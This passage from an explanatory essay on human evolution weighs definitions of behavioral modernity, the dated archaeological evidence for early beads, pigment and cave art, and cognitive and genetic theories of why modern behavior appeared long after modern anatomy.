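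Even so, Meneganzin and Currie would keep the concept of behavioral modernity. Besides their doubts about measuring variability, they argue that there is still something to explain, because remains from 100,000 to 50,000 years ago show much more flexible and complex ways of life than those from 300,000 to 200,000 years ago. They also expect the explanations to have something in common, even though the objects do not, because population size and reliable social learning may be part of every explanation.

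The difference between the two periods is a good reason to keep some name for the change. Shared causes are a riskier reason. Meneganzin and Currie suggest that these processes might "perhaps even constitute" behavioral modernity. If they did, population and learning would have produced it by definition, and no evidence could count against that. For testing explanations of the lag, it is safer to define behavioral modernity by what people left behind and investigate its causes separately.

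### How each definition changes the lag

The table uses 200,000 years ago as its starting point. The symbol test has two rows because researchers disagree about which objects pass it. Tattersall dates the first shell ornaments to about 100,000 years ago, but Stibbard-Hawkes cites pierced shells at least 142,000 years old. The archaeologist Richard Klein accepts only art and ornaments he considers indisputable, which first appear 50,000 to 40,000 years ago.

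| Definition | Start of modern behavior | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| European trait lists | About 40,000 years ago | About 160,000 years |
| McBrearty and Brooks's four abilities | Gradual, from 300,000 to 250,000 years ago | No single figure |
| Symbols, including pierced shells | At least 142,000 years ago | At most 58,000 years |
| Symbols, undisputed cases only | 50,000 to 40,000 years ago | 150,000 to 160,000 years |
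| Shea's variability | No starting point; already wide in the oldest tools he studied | None visible in stone tools |
| Range of recorded foragers | Cannot be dated from missing symbols | Unknown |

If archaeologists followed Kuipers and colleagues strictly, they could date the first symbols only from objects with a known link to historical ones. In some regions, those objects might be no older than the first writing.

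Depending on the definition, the lag between modern anatomy and modern behavior can range from nothing to most of our species' history. Hunter-gatherers could meet any of these definitions, since none requires farming or cities. Even if people behaved in fully modern ways from the start, we would still need to explain why farming began so much later.

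## What the archaeological record shows

Since 2000, archaeologists have found ornaments and art far older than 50,000 to 40,000 years, the age that many of them once accepted for the earliest examples. Radiocarbon dating works only for roughly the last 50,000 years, so researchers date most of these finds in other ways.

Optical dating shows how long buried grains of sand have been in the dark. It works much like the method used on burnt flint at Jebel Irhoud, except that sunlight rather than fire empties the grains of stored energy. Uranium-series dating uses calcite, a mineral that dripping water leaves on cave walls and floors. The water carries uranium but almost no thorium. Uranium slowly decays into thorium, so the proportion of thorium shows how long ago the calcite formed.

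### Pigment and carried stone

Ochre has the longest history of any material that archaeologists connect with symbols. According to *Evidence for symbolic use of ochre by Micoquian Neanderthals in Crimea*, rocks usable as pigment appear at sites at least 400,000 years old in both Africa and Europe, earlier than any known *Homo sapiens*. Because ochre also has practical uses, many researchers won't accept it as a sign of symbolism without other evidence. Others reply that a long habit of using ochre would soon have acquired a meaning, which is plausible but inferred from recent traditional peoples, among whom practical and symbolic uses go together.

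At Olorgesailie, in Kenya, people made red pigment from iron-rich rocks between about 320,000 and 295,000 years ago, according to *Long-distance stone transport and pigment use in the earliest Middle Stone Age*. They also made stone points, and got some of their stone from at least 25 to 50 kilometers away. The dates come from argon and uranium-series methods. The main doubts are who these people were, since nobody has found human fossils there from this period, and how they got the stone. The Gazette, a newspaper, reported that the distances are too short to settle whether they traded with distant groups or walked to get the stone themselves.

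People at Jojosi, in South Africa, also returned to the same area for stone over more than 100,000 years. *Specialised and persistent raw material procurement by humans in the Middle Pleistocene* gives luminescence dates for their visits, which cluster around 220,000, 160,000 and 110,000 years ago. The clusters are about 50,000 years apart, so later visitors may have discovered the stone for themselves.

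Ochre gradually became more common at sites in eastern and southern Africa, and almost all sites from after 160,000 years ago contain it, according to *First identification of an evolving Middle Stone Age ochre culture*. Until recently, excavators did not always record ochre, so the early part of this trend is uncertain.

### Shell beads

The table lists the main early bead sites. Most of the ages come from *Early Middle Stone Age personal ornaments from Bizmoune Cave, Essaouira, Morocco* (Sehasseh, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021), and most of the counts from *Aterian shell beads from the coastal site of El Mnasra Cave* (Campmas, Lebon and colleagues, 2026). Electron spin resonance, used at two of the sites, measures the effects of natural radiation on teeth.

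| Site | Years ago | Shells | Dating method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bizmoune, Morocco | At least 142,000 | 33 | Uranium series |
| Skhul, Israel | 135,000 to 100,000 | 2 | Uranium series and electron spin resonance |
| Contrebandiers, Morocco | About 115,000 | 151 | Optical |
| El Mnasra, Morocco | Between 115,000 and 74,000 | 281 | Optical and electron spin resonance |
| Blombos, South Africa | 100,000 to 76,000 | 68 | Optical |
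| Taforalt, Morocco | About 82,000 | 36 | Thermoluminescence of burnt stone |

The Bizmoune date depends heavily on one piece of calcite that formed within the bead layer, near the cave mouth. Most of the beads lay several meters farther back. The layers slope down toward the entrance, so a bead at the back that is as deep as the calcite belongs to an older part of the layer. Most of the beads were even deeper, so the team concluded that many of them are older than the calcite.

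However, optical dates from the same layer are younger, and no older than those from the layers above. Sehasseh and colleagues suspect that radioactive material built up in the lower deposits after people left the beads there. If so, the radiation measured today would be stronger than what the grains received for most of their history, making the calculated ages too young. They have not yet tested this explanation. A sheet of calcite covering the bead layer gives a safer minimum age of about 103,000 years.

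The Skhul sample is tiny, and its date range spans 35,000 years. At Taforalt and El Mnasra, it is hard to show that people made the holes. Some shells have gravel trapped inside, which indicates that they lay on a beach before people collected them, and waves or predators may have pierced them there. But these collections include fewer unpierced shells than a random handful from a beach would, so people seem to have chosen the ones with holes. Wear is better evidence of use. At El Mnasra, 154 shells have smoothed hole edges, worn facets or traces of pigment. At Bizmoune, three-quarters of the shells have polish and scratches around the natural opening, but only about a fifth have them at the tip, a difference that suggests use rather than movement in the soil.

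### Paint, heated stone and weapons

People made ochre paint in a workshop at Blombos Cave about 100,000 years ago. The cave's engraved ochre is 100,000 to 75,000 years old, according to *Palaeoproteomic investigation of archaeological sediments associated with ochre use*. The dates for the deposits come largely from optical dating of single sand grains. Jacobs and Hayes found that this method gave consistent results under several alternative procedures. The main doubt is what the paint and engravings were for, since paint can protect skin as well as decorate it, and nobody knows what the engraved patterns meant, if anything. In *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language*, Tattersall emphasizes that Blombos has several engraved pieces, since a shared tradition should leave more than one example.

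At Pinnacle Point, also on the South African coast, people were treating stone with fire at least 72,000 years ago, a date that also comes from luminescence methods. Tattersall thinks this treatment almost certainly required symbolic planning, though he argues that most practical skills of the Paleolithic are poor evidence of a modern mind. He makes an exception for heated stone because the process seems complicated, but people can learn a complicated process by watching others.

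Usually only the stone points of a weapon survive. Jacobs, Roberts and colleagues (2008), in *Ages for the Middle Stone Age of Southern Africa*, report wear and residues showing that people were fixing stone tips to handles or shafts by about 70,000 years ago. The evidence for bows is less direct. Hunt's *Prehistoric cave discoveries hint at shared culture between Neanderthals and humans* describes finely made points from Grotte Mandrin, in southern France, that may have tipped arrows. *Homo sapiens* used them there between about 57,000 and 52,000 years ago, according to calibrated dates in Slimak (2022). No bow from that time survives.

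### The oldest cave art

The oldest known cave art is a faint hand stencil in Liang Metanduno, a cave on Muna, a small island off Sulawesi. It is at least 67,800 years old. This is a minimum age because the team dated calcite that had grown over the pigment after the stencil was made. Scientific American's *Oldest cave art ever found discovered in Indonesia* reports that researchers had studied the cave's paintings for years without noticing the stencil, and that another nearby is about 60,900 years old.

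Water can wash uranium out of the calcite while leaving the thorium behind, which makes the calcite seem too old. In *Rock art may be far older than modern humans in Sulawesi*, Hawks explains that water seeping in from outside should affect the outermost, youngest layers most, making them appear to be the oldest. The team checked for this reversal and found none.

It is less clear who made the stencil. The team credits *Homo sapiens*, partly because it treats the art itself as a sign of their arrival. Hawks objects to this reasoning and points out that stone tools at another Sulawesi site stayed much the same from more than 130,000 years ago until 40,000 years ago, with no sign of newcomers. He thinks Denisovans, an extinct group of humans related to Neanderthals, may well have made the stencil. Until someone finds fossils of the right age, the stencil is better evidence of when people were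 making art than of which group made it.

The oldest known picture of a scene is also on Sulawesi and shows humanlike figures with a pig. *Narrative cave art in Indonesia by 51,200 years ago* reports that it is at least 51,200 years old. The researchers used a laser to date tiny areas of calcite close to the paint. The same technique raised the minimum age of a hunting scene in another cave from 43,900 to about 48,000 years. The main doubt is again whether the calcite had lost uranium.

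### Innovations that came and went

Many of the early innovations disappeared, and some came back much later. The best-studied examples are the Still Bay and the Howiesons Poort, two stone tool industries of southern Africa. Still Bay toolmakers shaped thin, pointed blades on both faces, probably for spearheads. Howiesons Poort toolmakers struck long blades and blunted one edge of some pieces to fix them into a handle or shaft. Archaeologists have also found bone tools, shell beads and engravings on ochre or ostrich eggshell alongside these tools.

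Earlier dates for the Still Bay and Howiesons Poort industries had come from different laboratories and methods, so nobody could tell whether one had led directly into the other. Jacobs and colleagues therefore had one person measure 54 samples from nine sites on a single instrument. They estimated that the Still Bay lasted from 71,900 to 71,000 years ago, and the Howiesons Poort from 64,800 to 59,500 years ago. The gap between them was about 6,700 years, with a 95% range of 2,700 to 9,300. Neither industry coincided with a particular kind of climate. Jacobs and Hayes later added dates from Blombos and found that the Still Bay probably lasted about 900 years, and no more than 6,600.

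Tribolo, Mercier and Douville, in *OSL and TL dating of the Middle Stone Age sequence at Diepkloof*, found a very different chronology for Diepkloof, one of the nine sites. They date the Still Bay there to about 109,000 years ago and the Howiesons Poort to between about 109,000 and 52,000 years ago. They suspect that Jacobs and colleagues underestimated the radiation stored in the grains. Jacobs and Roberts (2017), in *Single-grain OSL chronologies for the Still Bay and Howieson's Poort industries*, reran the analysis and found that their dates and the gap held under two of three sets of assumptions. De la Peña (2015), in *Refining Our Understanding of Howiesons Poort Lithic Technology*, notes that the two teams sampled different parts of the excavation, but the cause of the disagreement remains unknown.

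Both teams could be partly right. *The Still Bay and Howiesons Poort at Sibudu and Blombos* lists dates between about 66,000 and 59,000 years ago for the "classic" Howiesons Poort at several other sites, and matches it only to the later phases at Diepkloof. The industry may have started early at Diepkloof and spread much later. But if the long chronology holds more widely, the two industries in southern Africa were not quick bursts of invention. *Neandertal Demise* points out that they would then have lasted about as long as Neanderthal industries of the same period, which some researchers had used as examples of slow change.

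An older technique clearly returned, whichever chronology is right. Howiesons Poort tools look so much like those of the Later Stone Age, which followed the Middle Stone Age in Africa, that archaeologists once placed the industry at the boundary between the two periods. Excavations at Klasies River then showed that it belonged in the middle of the Middle Stone Age. The blunted tools had become common, declined, and become common again tens of thousands of years later. Perhaps populations lost skills when they shrank or became isolated from one another.

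Losing these tools did not mean a general decline. *Multi-scalar Analysis of a Southern African Assemblage* describes more varied toolmaking after the Howiesons Poort than during it. It says archaeologists neglected the later period because they focused on the two famous industries.

Beads also disappeared. At El Mnasra, Campmas and colleagues found none in the deposits below the main bead layer and only nine shells in the three units above it. They call bead use there "ephemeral," although the main layer could cover as much as 40,000 years. Sehasseh and colleagues describe a stable culture across northwestern Africa that included shell beads until about 60,000 years ago. Both descriptions can be right if some groups gave up beads while others kept them. Beads became common in Europe only from about 42,000 years ago, according to *Paleolithic eyed needles and the evolution of dress*.

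### Neanderthals

If Neanderthals made art and ornaments, these modern behaviors did not require modern anatomy, and it may be wrong to measure the lag between anatomy and behavior from the origin of our species.

Tattersall accepts that Neanderthals occasionally made objects that suggest symbolic behavior, such as eagle talons notched for stringing and a deeply engraved hatch pattern. He considers these isolated cases, not part of a wider tradition. That fairly describes many Neanderthal finds, but it would also fit the two shells from Skhul, which researchers readily accept as *Homo sapiens* ornaments.

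Cave art in Spain would be stronger evidence. In 2018, Dirk Hoffmann and colleagues published uranium-series dates for markings in Spanish caves, including Maltravieso and La Pasiega. *Exploring the utility of Geometric Morphometrics to analyse prehistoric hand stencils* gives the older of two dates for stencils at Maltravieso as about 70,000 years, with a lower limit of about 66,700. That is long before the known arrival of *Homo sapiens* in Spain, so Neanderthals would be the obvious makers. The other date is only about 42,000 years, which does not contradict the older one because calcite can begin to grow at any time after someone paints a wall. But the case for Neanderthals therefore rests on the oldest samples, which a loss of uranium would affect most.

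In 2020 a large group of rock-art specialists replied that there was still no archaeological evidence of Neanderthal cave art in Iberia. Hawks thinks Neanderthals probably did make the markings. The Sulawesi stencil is only about 1,100 years older than the minimum age for Maltravieso (The Art Newspaper, 2026). Both dates come from uranium in calcite, so researchers who accept one and reject the other should be able to name a difference between the samples other than who is supposed to have made the art.

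*Long-term cultural continuity across the Neanderthal–modern human sequence at Üçağızlı II Cave* (Baykara, Turan and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison of Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. Neanderthals lived in this cave in southern Turkey from 77,000 to 59,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* from 59,000 to 47,000 years ago. Hunt reports that the team identified the two species from four loose teeth and a piece of jaw with two more, and dated these fossils from the surrounding sediment. Both species hunted wild goats, deer and boar, made similar flint tools, and brought home the shells of *Columbella rustica*, a sea snail too small to be worth eating.

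Kyoto University's *A common culture of cave dwellers* (2026) quotes a team member who says the two groups were probably "sharing symbolic preferences." The shells are weak evidence for that. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, counts 59 inedible shells from the cave. Of these, 29 were *Columbella*, and only six of the 29 had holes. Showing a strong preference would require knowing how common the snail was on nearby beaches. The team acknowledges that it cannot prove the two groups met. The later people might have learned from Neanderthals, or both might have responded to the same coast and the same animals.

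The *Homo sapiens* at Üçağızlı II lived at about the same time as those at Grotte Mandrin, whose tools were very different from the local Neanderthals'. Ludovic Slimak, who led excavations at Mandrin, told Hunt that the people at Üçağızlı II seemed to belong to a deeply rooted local tradition. Evidently, *Homo sapiens* could live much as Neanderthals did as late as 47,000 years ago, so an archaeologist could not have told from their tools alone which species made them.

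### False lags

An apparent lag can be false if the evidence of earlier behavior has decayed. South Africa's Free State province has only one rock shelter with Middle Stone Age deposits, and no animal bones survive in those layers, according to *Pleistocene archaeology and environments of the Free State, South Africa*. People there could have worn bone ornaments for tens of thousands of years without any surviving. *The effects of climate change on the Pleistocene rock art of Sulawesi* reports that the oldest dated paintings in the island's Maros-Pangkep area survive only on hardened rock surfaces. Paintings on softer surfaces have probably flaked away.

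Archaeologists have also searched some places much more thoroughly than others. Maros-Pangkep has more than 300 known rock-art sites, and surveys still find new ones every year. At Üçağızlı II, systematic excavation began only in 2020.

Rising seas have hidden other evidence. Bizmoune is 12 kilometers from the coast today, but was 30 to 50 kilometers from it when people left the beads. The sea has since covered a strip of land roughly 20 to 40 kilometers wide, including the beaches where people would have gathered the shells. Camps near the old shore may have had far more beads than Bizmoune, since El Mnasra, which is close to a good source of shells, has over eight times as many.

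Archaeologists can check whether decay explains a lack of artifacts by looking for other remains of the same material. At El Mnasra, one of the layers with hardly any beads is rich in other mollusk shells, so decay cannot easily explain why beads are so rare there. Ochre and stone last longer than shell or bone, so the spread of ochre before 160,000 years ago is more likely to reflect a real change in habits.

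The oldest known art on Sulawesi was 45,500 years old as of 2021, 51,200 as of 2024, and 67,800 as of 2026. Since new searches keep moving the date back this quickly, people probably began making art earlier than the current record. If many more searches find nothing older, the lag between modern anatomy and modern behavior is more likely to be real. Excavations would be especially useful on coasts where the seabed drops steeply, because the shoreline there moved much less as sea level changed, and more camps should remain on dry land.

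Farming is much harder to miss than a few shells, because farmers leave houses, stored grain and the remains of plants and animals that differ from their wild relatives. A farming people of 100,000 years ago could have gone undetected only if they lived almost entirely on land now underwater or in places where hardly anything survives. A widespread farming economy would almost certainly have left traces, though a few failed attempts at growing food might not have.

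### Which lags have shrunk

The lag before the first symbolic objects has shrunk the most since 2000. In 2000, many archaeologists accepted a lag of 150,000 years or more, counting from 200,000 years ago. The Bizmoune beads reduce it to at most 58,000 years, or at most 97,000 using only the safer minimum date for the bead layer.

The estimated lag before the Upper Paleolithic pattern has changed little, because archaeologists have found no earlier case of the whole pattern lasting over wide areas. The Howiesons Poort might qualify if a temporary combination were enough, since it had engravings and multi-part weapons across much of southern Africa. That would reduce the lag to about 135,000 years on the short chronology.

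The lags before farming and cities have not shrunk, and the earlier date for beads has lengthened the time between the first ornaments and the first farms. In 2000 that gap seemed to be 30,000 to 40,000 years, and it may now be more than 130,000. This makes it much harder to argue that people took up farming soon after they became able to use symbols.

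## Whether the mind changed after the body

The first people with modern skeletons may not have had modern minds. If so, art, varied tools and perhaps farming came late because the mental abilities they required evolved late. Archaeologists and linguists have proposed several changes in the mind, with dates between about 160,000 and 40,000 years ago. Genetics provides a demanding test of these proposals, because the ancestors of some living peoples had already separated by most of those dates.

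### A mutation 50,000 years ago

In *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins*, Klein (1995) noted that larger brains had broadly coincided with new kinds of tools for more than two million years. The brain reached roughly its present size more than 150,000 years ago, but Klein saw no comparable advance in behavior until 50,000 to 40,000 years ago. He proposed that the brain's organization changed then, and suggested that this change made rapid, grammatical speech possible. By 2000, he was attributing modern behavior to a "selectively advantageous genetic mutation," in a passage reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The pace of elaboration of early human culture* (2006).

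On this theory, the new behaviors should appear together and abruptly, first in Africa, then in western Asia and finally in Europe. Earlier finds that look modern should be rare and crude, or turn out to be wrongly dated. Afterward, culture should change quickly while the skeleton hardly changes. The European record fits these predictions well.

Klein acknowledged that the theory is hard to test on fossils because skulls preserve little of the brain's organization. But he said that "relatively large numbers of highly patterned objects from well-documented contexts" older than 50,000 years would count against it. The strongest evidence against it that he knew of was a set of barbed bone points from Katanda, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Hippopotamus teeth found with the points and sand that had covered them gave dates between 155,000 and 90,000 years ago. But he noted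 that larger collections from other African sites of about the same age contained no shaped bone tools and no sign of fishing.

The beads and engraved ochre from Blombos Cave have since become a bigger problem for the theory, because they nearly meet Klein's own standard.

Klein also argued against the main alternative, that people had long possessed the ability and began to use it after some social or technological change. He called this more circular than his own theory, because it doesn't explain why society or technology changed so suddenly. But he had inferred the change in the brain largely from the behavior it was supposed to explain, so his theory has much the same weakness, and both explanations need independent evidence.

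### A larger working memory

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind and use it despite distractions. In the psychologist Alan Baddeley's model, a central executive directs attention, one store briefly holds speech sounds, and another briefly holds images and locations. Coolidge and Wynn (2005), in *Working Memory, its Executive Functions, and the Emergence of Modern Thinking*, proposed that a mutation increased this capacity, probably after modern anatomy had appeared. They dated the mutation to between 130,000 and 60,000 years ago but allowed that it might have occurred 160,000 years ago or even earlier.

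They considered two possible effects of the mutation. It could have improved the general ability to keep a goal in mind, which would help people plan and think about things they couldn't see. Or it could have enlarged the store for speech sounds, so that people could produce and follow longer sentences with more complicated grammar. Studies suggest this store matters for language because children who are poor at repeating nonsense words also learn new words less well, even when their nonverbal memory is as good as other children's.

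The genetic support for the theory is indirect. In one study that Coolidge and Wynn cite, inherited differences accounted for about 56% of the variation in how many digits people could repeat. In another, a study of twins, the figure was 77% for a group of abilities that included planning and organizing. Both figures describe differences among living people. They show that genes affect working memory, but they are not evidence that a single mutation once enlarged it.

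The theory makes unusual archaeological predictions because most everyday tasks need little working memory. Coolidge and Wynn think stoneworking had reached its greatest complexity by 300,000 years ago, so they look instead for traps and fish weirs, which people build to work later, sometimes with nobody there. The oldest surviving examples are about 9,000 years old, and stone structures for driving gazelle in western Asia may be about 12,000 years old. Harpoons and other elaborate weapons that people had to prepare well before a hunt might extend the evidence back another 20,000 years, or perhaps 70,000.

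That still leaves a long gap between the proposed mutation and the clearest signs of it. The decay of wood and fiber may explain much of the gap, but it also means that a lack of early traps can't refute the theory. Coolidge and Wynn cite another researcher, Russell, who suggested that the necessary brain circuits existed for at least 50,000 years before anyone used them for symbols. If so, the theory still leaves a sapient paradox, but one that starts later.

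### Joining separate abilities

A mind could also become modern by combining abilities it already had. Mithen (1996), in *The Early Prehistory of Human Social Behaviour*, argued that earlier humans kept their thinking about people largely separate from their thinking about nature and tools. He was trying to explain why the fossils and environments of early humans suggest complex and varied social lives, while their sites seem to show small groups with little social structure. If early humans never used objects to manage their relationships, a complex social life could have left almost no trace.

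Mithen calls the later joining of these domains cognitive fluidity, and thinks it becomes visible about 50,000 years ago. One of his examples is the arrows of San hunters in the Kalahari, which are effective weapons and also show which group the hunter belongs to by the shape of the arrowhead. The theory predicts that before the domains were joined, nobody made such things, wore ornaments or thought of animals as relatives.

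Mithen gives a later version in *This is what a Neanderthal conversation would have sounded like*. He attributes the change to genes that altered after our ancestors separated from the Neanderthals', and thinks these alterations linked parts of the brain that had been relatively isolated. On his account, Neanderthals had words and some grammar but no metaphor, which applies knowledge of one subject to another. He suggests that modern people were able to invent farming because they could think of plants and animals as children who needed food and protection.

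The early beads are hard to reconcile with a date of 50,000 years ago. At least 100,000 years ago, people were combining all three domains by taking natural objects, working them or choosing them for their holes, and wearing them for others to see. Moving the date back would solve this problem, but then cognitive fluidity could not explain why farming took so much longer. Mithen has instead kept to late dates. According to Undark's *You Talking to Me?*, a review of his 2024 book, he puts "fully modern language" at about 40,000 years ago.

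### Late language

Many linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky think that grammar depends on one simple operation, called Merge, which joins two items into a unit that can itself be joined to something else. For example, "red" and "bead" form "red bead," which can become part of "wear the red bead." Such a simple operation could have arisen in a single step. According to *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language*, Robert Berwick and Chomsky date that step to about 80,000 years ago and attribute it to a minor biological change. They think Merge at first served only private thought and people connected it to speech later.

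Tattersall agrees that language arrived late and suddenly, but he doesn't think it required a mutation at the time. In his view, the reorganization of the body that produced modern skeletons about 200,000 years ago also happened to produce a brain capable of language. People went on thinking in the old way for another 100,000 years, until some of them began attaching meanings to particular sounds. He compares this to the ancestors of birds, which had feathers long before they flew.

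He objects that Berwick and Chomsky give no reason why a change useful only for private thought should have spread through the species. This objection isn't decisive, since private thought could help a person survive by improving their planning. He is more persuasive when he points out that modern people without a shared language have invented a structured sign language, which shows that a brain capable of language can produce one without any new mutation.

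If language depended on a mutation 80,000 years ago, only people who inherited it could have learned to speak as we do, whereas if Tattersall is right, language could have spread between groups by learning, and its beginning need not have left a trace in the skull or genome. But the Bizmoune beads are probably older than the date he proposes, and if they were symbols, symbolic thought began earlier than he thinks. Tattersall also accepts the sapient paradox, because he thinks people had an ability they didn't use for 100,000 years.

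### The argument from shared capacity

Renfrew's argument from shared language concerned peoples who separated about 60,000 years ago. Some populations within Africa separated much earlier, which allows a stronger version:

1. All living peoples have full language, and their children can learn any other people's language and skills.
2. Some of their lineages separated well before 50,000 years ago.
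3. When separate lineages share a complex ability, they probably inherited it from common ancestors.

If all three premises hold, the capacity is older than the earliest separation.

The first premise requires only that every population has enough of the ability to do what the others do, not that everyone has identical abilities. The evidence for it is very good. Linguists know of no people without a full language, and children adopted into another society grow up speaking its language.

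The evidence for early separation comes mainly from the San of southern Africa, who belong to one of the deepest known branches of living people. In 2016 Swapan Mallick and colleagues compared genomes from 142 populations worldwide and found that the ancestors of the San had begun to separate from other people by about 200,000 years ago. The separation was mostly complete more than 100,000 years ago. In 2017 Carina Schlebusch and colleagues, using ancient DNA from southern Africa, proposed an earlier date, between 350,000 and 260,000 years ago. In the population histories that Ragsdale and colleagues favored, the earliest split came 135,000 to 120,000 years ago. Some disagreement is expected because a gradual separation has no single date, but all these estimates are far earlier than 50,000 years ago.

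The linguist Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues, including Tattersall, applied this reasoning to language in 2025. Drawing on 15 genetic studies, they put the first split at about 135,000 years ago and concluded that the capacity for language must have existed by then. This is a minimum age, so the capacity could be much older. It also gives little indication of when people began to talk. According to Language Log's *The origin of human language*, Miyagawa thinks people had the capacity for some time before they created the first languages.

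The third premise is the most open to dispute. Separated populations still met occasionally, so a mutation could have arisen in one of them after the split and reached the others through interbreeding. A very useful variant needs only a few carriers to become established in a new population.

However, a mutation that spread in this way should have left evidence. Everyone alive would have inherited the DNA around it from the one person in whom it arose, so that stretch would be unusually similar in people worldwide. Mallick and colleagues looked for places where all the genomes they studied shared a recent ancestor. Apart from mitochondrial DNA and the Y chromosome, they found none where that ancestor lived less than about 400,000 years ago. They left out a small fraction of the genome that is difficult to study, so they could have missed a crucial mutation, but few places remain where it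 could be.

The mutation would also have needed time to spread. In a simple textbook model, a favorable variant takes about 2 ln(2*N*)/*s* generations to spread from a single copy to nearly everyone, where *N* is the number of breeding people and *s* is the advantage each copy gives. With 10,000 people and an advantage of 1%, that is about 2,000 generations, or 53,000 years. A very large advantage of 5% would shorten it to about 11,000 years. The model assumes one well-mixed population, and people scattered across Africa and Eurasia would have taken longer. A mutation that first occurred 50,000 years ago could hardly have reached everybody unless it was extraordinarily useful.

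Parallel selection is harder to rule out. Most mental traits depend on thousands of genetic variants that each have a tiny effect, and many of those variants existed before populations separated. If new ways of life favored the same variants everywhere, separate peoples could have changed in the same direction without any new mutation, and no stretch of DNA would trace back to a recent common ancestor. But life in the Kalahari, Australia and Ice Age Europe would have to have favored the same abilities, and there is no direct evidence that it did. This selection would also have been a response to changes in how people lived, so something else must have changed behavior first.

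The table shows how each theory fares if the earliest separation took place 135,000 to 120,000 years ago, the latest of the estimates above.

| Theory | Proposed date | New genetic change at that date? | Early enough for all living people to inherit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein | About 50,000 years ago | Yes | No |
| Coolidge and Wynn | 160,000 to 60,000 years ago | Yes | Only at the early end |
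| Mithen | Visible from about 50,000 years ago | Yes, though possibly well before it became visible | Only if the genetic change was much earlier |
| Berwick and Chomsky | About 80,000 years ago | Yes | No |
| Tattersall | About 100,000 years ago | No, the brain was ready by 200,000 years ago | Yes |

Theories that place the change in the brain early do not explain why the new behaviors later disappeared and returned, an objection that *The acheulean handaxe* also raises. People can have an ability and stop using it, so the change could still have been necessary for the behaviors, but it was evidently not sufficient. Whatever brought the behaviors back might also explain why they first appeared when they did.

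### Searching for the genes

Geneticists have also looked directly for the relevant changes. The best-known candidate is the gene FOXP2. In 2001 researchers found that a damaged copy causes severe problems with speech and grammar. The human version of its protein differs from the chimpanzee version in two places. In 2002 Wolfgang Enard, Svante Pääbo and colleagues reported signs that selection had spread the human version within about the past 200,000 years, which seemed to fit a late origin of language. They later put the human version into mice, and the mice's calls changed.

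The dating did not hold up. Neanderthals turned out to have the same two changes, so both probably arose before our lineage separated from theirs. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues looked again for recent selection in a larger and more varied sample and found none. They concluded that the earlier result probably came from the makeup of the original sample, which included few Africans. Mallick and colleagues found that everyone's copies of FOXP2 last shared a common ancestor more than a million years ago.

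FOXP2 may still help explain the difference between us and Neanderthals. People outside Africa inherited some Neanderthal DNA, but Song, Greenberg and colleagues note in *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain* (2026) that a large region containing FOXP2 has none. Natural selection may have removed the Neanderthal DNA there because our own version worked better. But the region is large, so the advantage could come from another gene or from a nearby stretch of DNA that controls one.

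A more recent candidate is NOVA1, a gene that affects how nerve cells process the instructions copied from many other genes. Nearly all living people have a version whose protein differs by one amino acid from that of Neanderthals and Denisovans. In 2025 Yoko Tajima, Robert Darnell and colleagues edited mice to have the modern human version. Pups separated from their mothers called differently from unedited mice, as did adult males calling to females. But mice don't have language, and the change in their calls could come from altered control of the throat as easily as from anything related to grammar.

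The gene TKTL1 may have changed the number of brain cells. Most living people have a version whose protein differs from the Neanderthal one by one amino acid. In 2022, Anneline Pinson, Wieland Huttner and colleagues added the modern version to the developing brains of mice and ferrets, which then produced more of a type of stem cell that gives rise to neurons. The team also grew human brain tissue in the laboratory and edited it to carry the Neanderthal version, and this tissue produced fewer of those stem cells.

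Roberto Herai, Katerina Semendeferi and Alysson Muotri replied in 2023 that some living people carry the older version of TKTL1. Unless those people turn out to have difficulty with language or planning, the modern version can't be essential to a modern mind, although it could have contributed to one.

None of these genes supports a sudden change 50,000 years ago. The NOVA1 and TKTL1 changes could be hundreds of thousands of years old, because a comparison with Neanderthals shows only that they arose after the two lineages split. Song and colleagues conclude that more work is needed to determine which differences between archaic and modern people natural selection favored and which of them affected the brain.

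### Whether biology stood still

The shared-capacity argument concerns abilities that people already had when they separated. Renfrew also claimed that little has changed since. In a passage quoted in Discover's *Colin Renfrew as a vector for misinformation*, he based this claim partly on how similar living people's DNA is. The inference is weak because people alive today could closely resemble one another even if all of them had changed, and a small number of genetic differences can have large effects.

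Hawks and his colleagues argued that human evolution had sped up, based on DNA from 270 people of Nigerian, Japanese, Chinese and northern European descent. They identified recent selection by looking for long, unbroken blocks of DNA that many people share, according to Discover's *They Don't Make Homo Sapiens Like They Used To*. Parents shuffle their DNA when they pass it on, which gradually breaks up long blocks, so a long block that many people still share has probably spread quickly and recently.

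"Recent Acceleration of Human Adaptive Evolution" attributes the faster pace of human evolution to population growth, since more people means more new mutations, including useful ones. It also reports a simulation in which people had always evolved at the recent rate. Humans and chimpanzees would then differ 160 times as much as they do, so the rate must have risen.

That conclusion depends on the team having identified selection correctly. Discover quotes the geneticist Jonathan Pritchard warning that this requires many assumptions about poorly known population sizes. The method also detects recent selection more easily than old selection, because older blocks of DNA have broken up. In 2011 Ryan Hernandez and colleagues reported that selection had rarely spread new mutations through whole populations during recent human evolution. Researchers agree much more widely about particular cases,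 such as lighter skin, resistance to malaria and the ability of adults to digest milk.

Evidence of selection on brain genes is harder to interpret. One variant of DRD4, a gene involved in the brain's response to dopamine, seems to have arisen about 50,000 years ago, and researchers have linked it to restlessness and novelty seeking. Although the date fits Klein's hypothesis, the variant cannot be what makes human minds modern, because most people lack it. According to Discover, only about 20% of Africans and Europeans carry it.

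Ancient DNA records change more directly, because it shows how common a variant was at different times. Song and colleagues describe an analysis of European history that used a database of more than 10,000 ancient people. The analysis found evidence of selection at 347 places in the genome over the past 10,000 years. The strongest selection acted on the immune system, and no single variant related to cognition showed a comparable effect. But taken together, variants associated with better performance on cognitive tests became more common, and those associated with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder became rarer.

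This is good evidence against complete stasis, even for the brain. Its implications for past minds are less clear, since researchers identified the cognitive variants by studying people in modern societies, where the variants may act indirectly. For example, in a 2017 study in Iceland, Augustine Kong and colleagues found that variants linked to less schooling were more strongly linked to having children early. The variants may affect education mainly by influencing when people start families.

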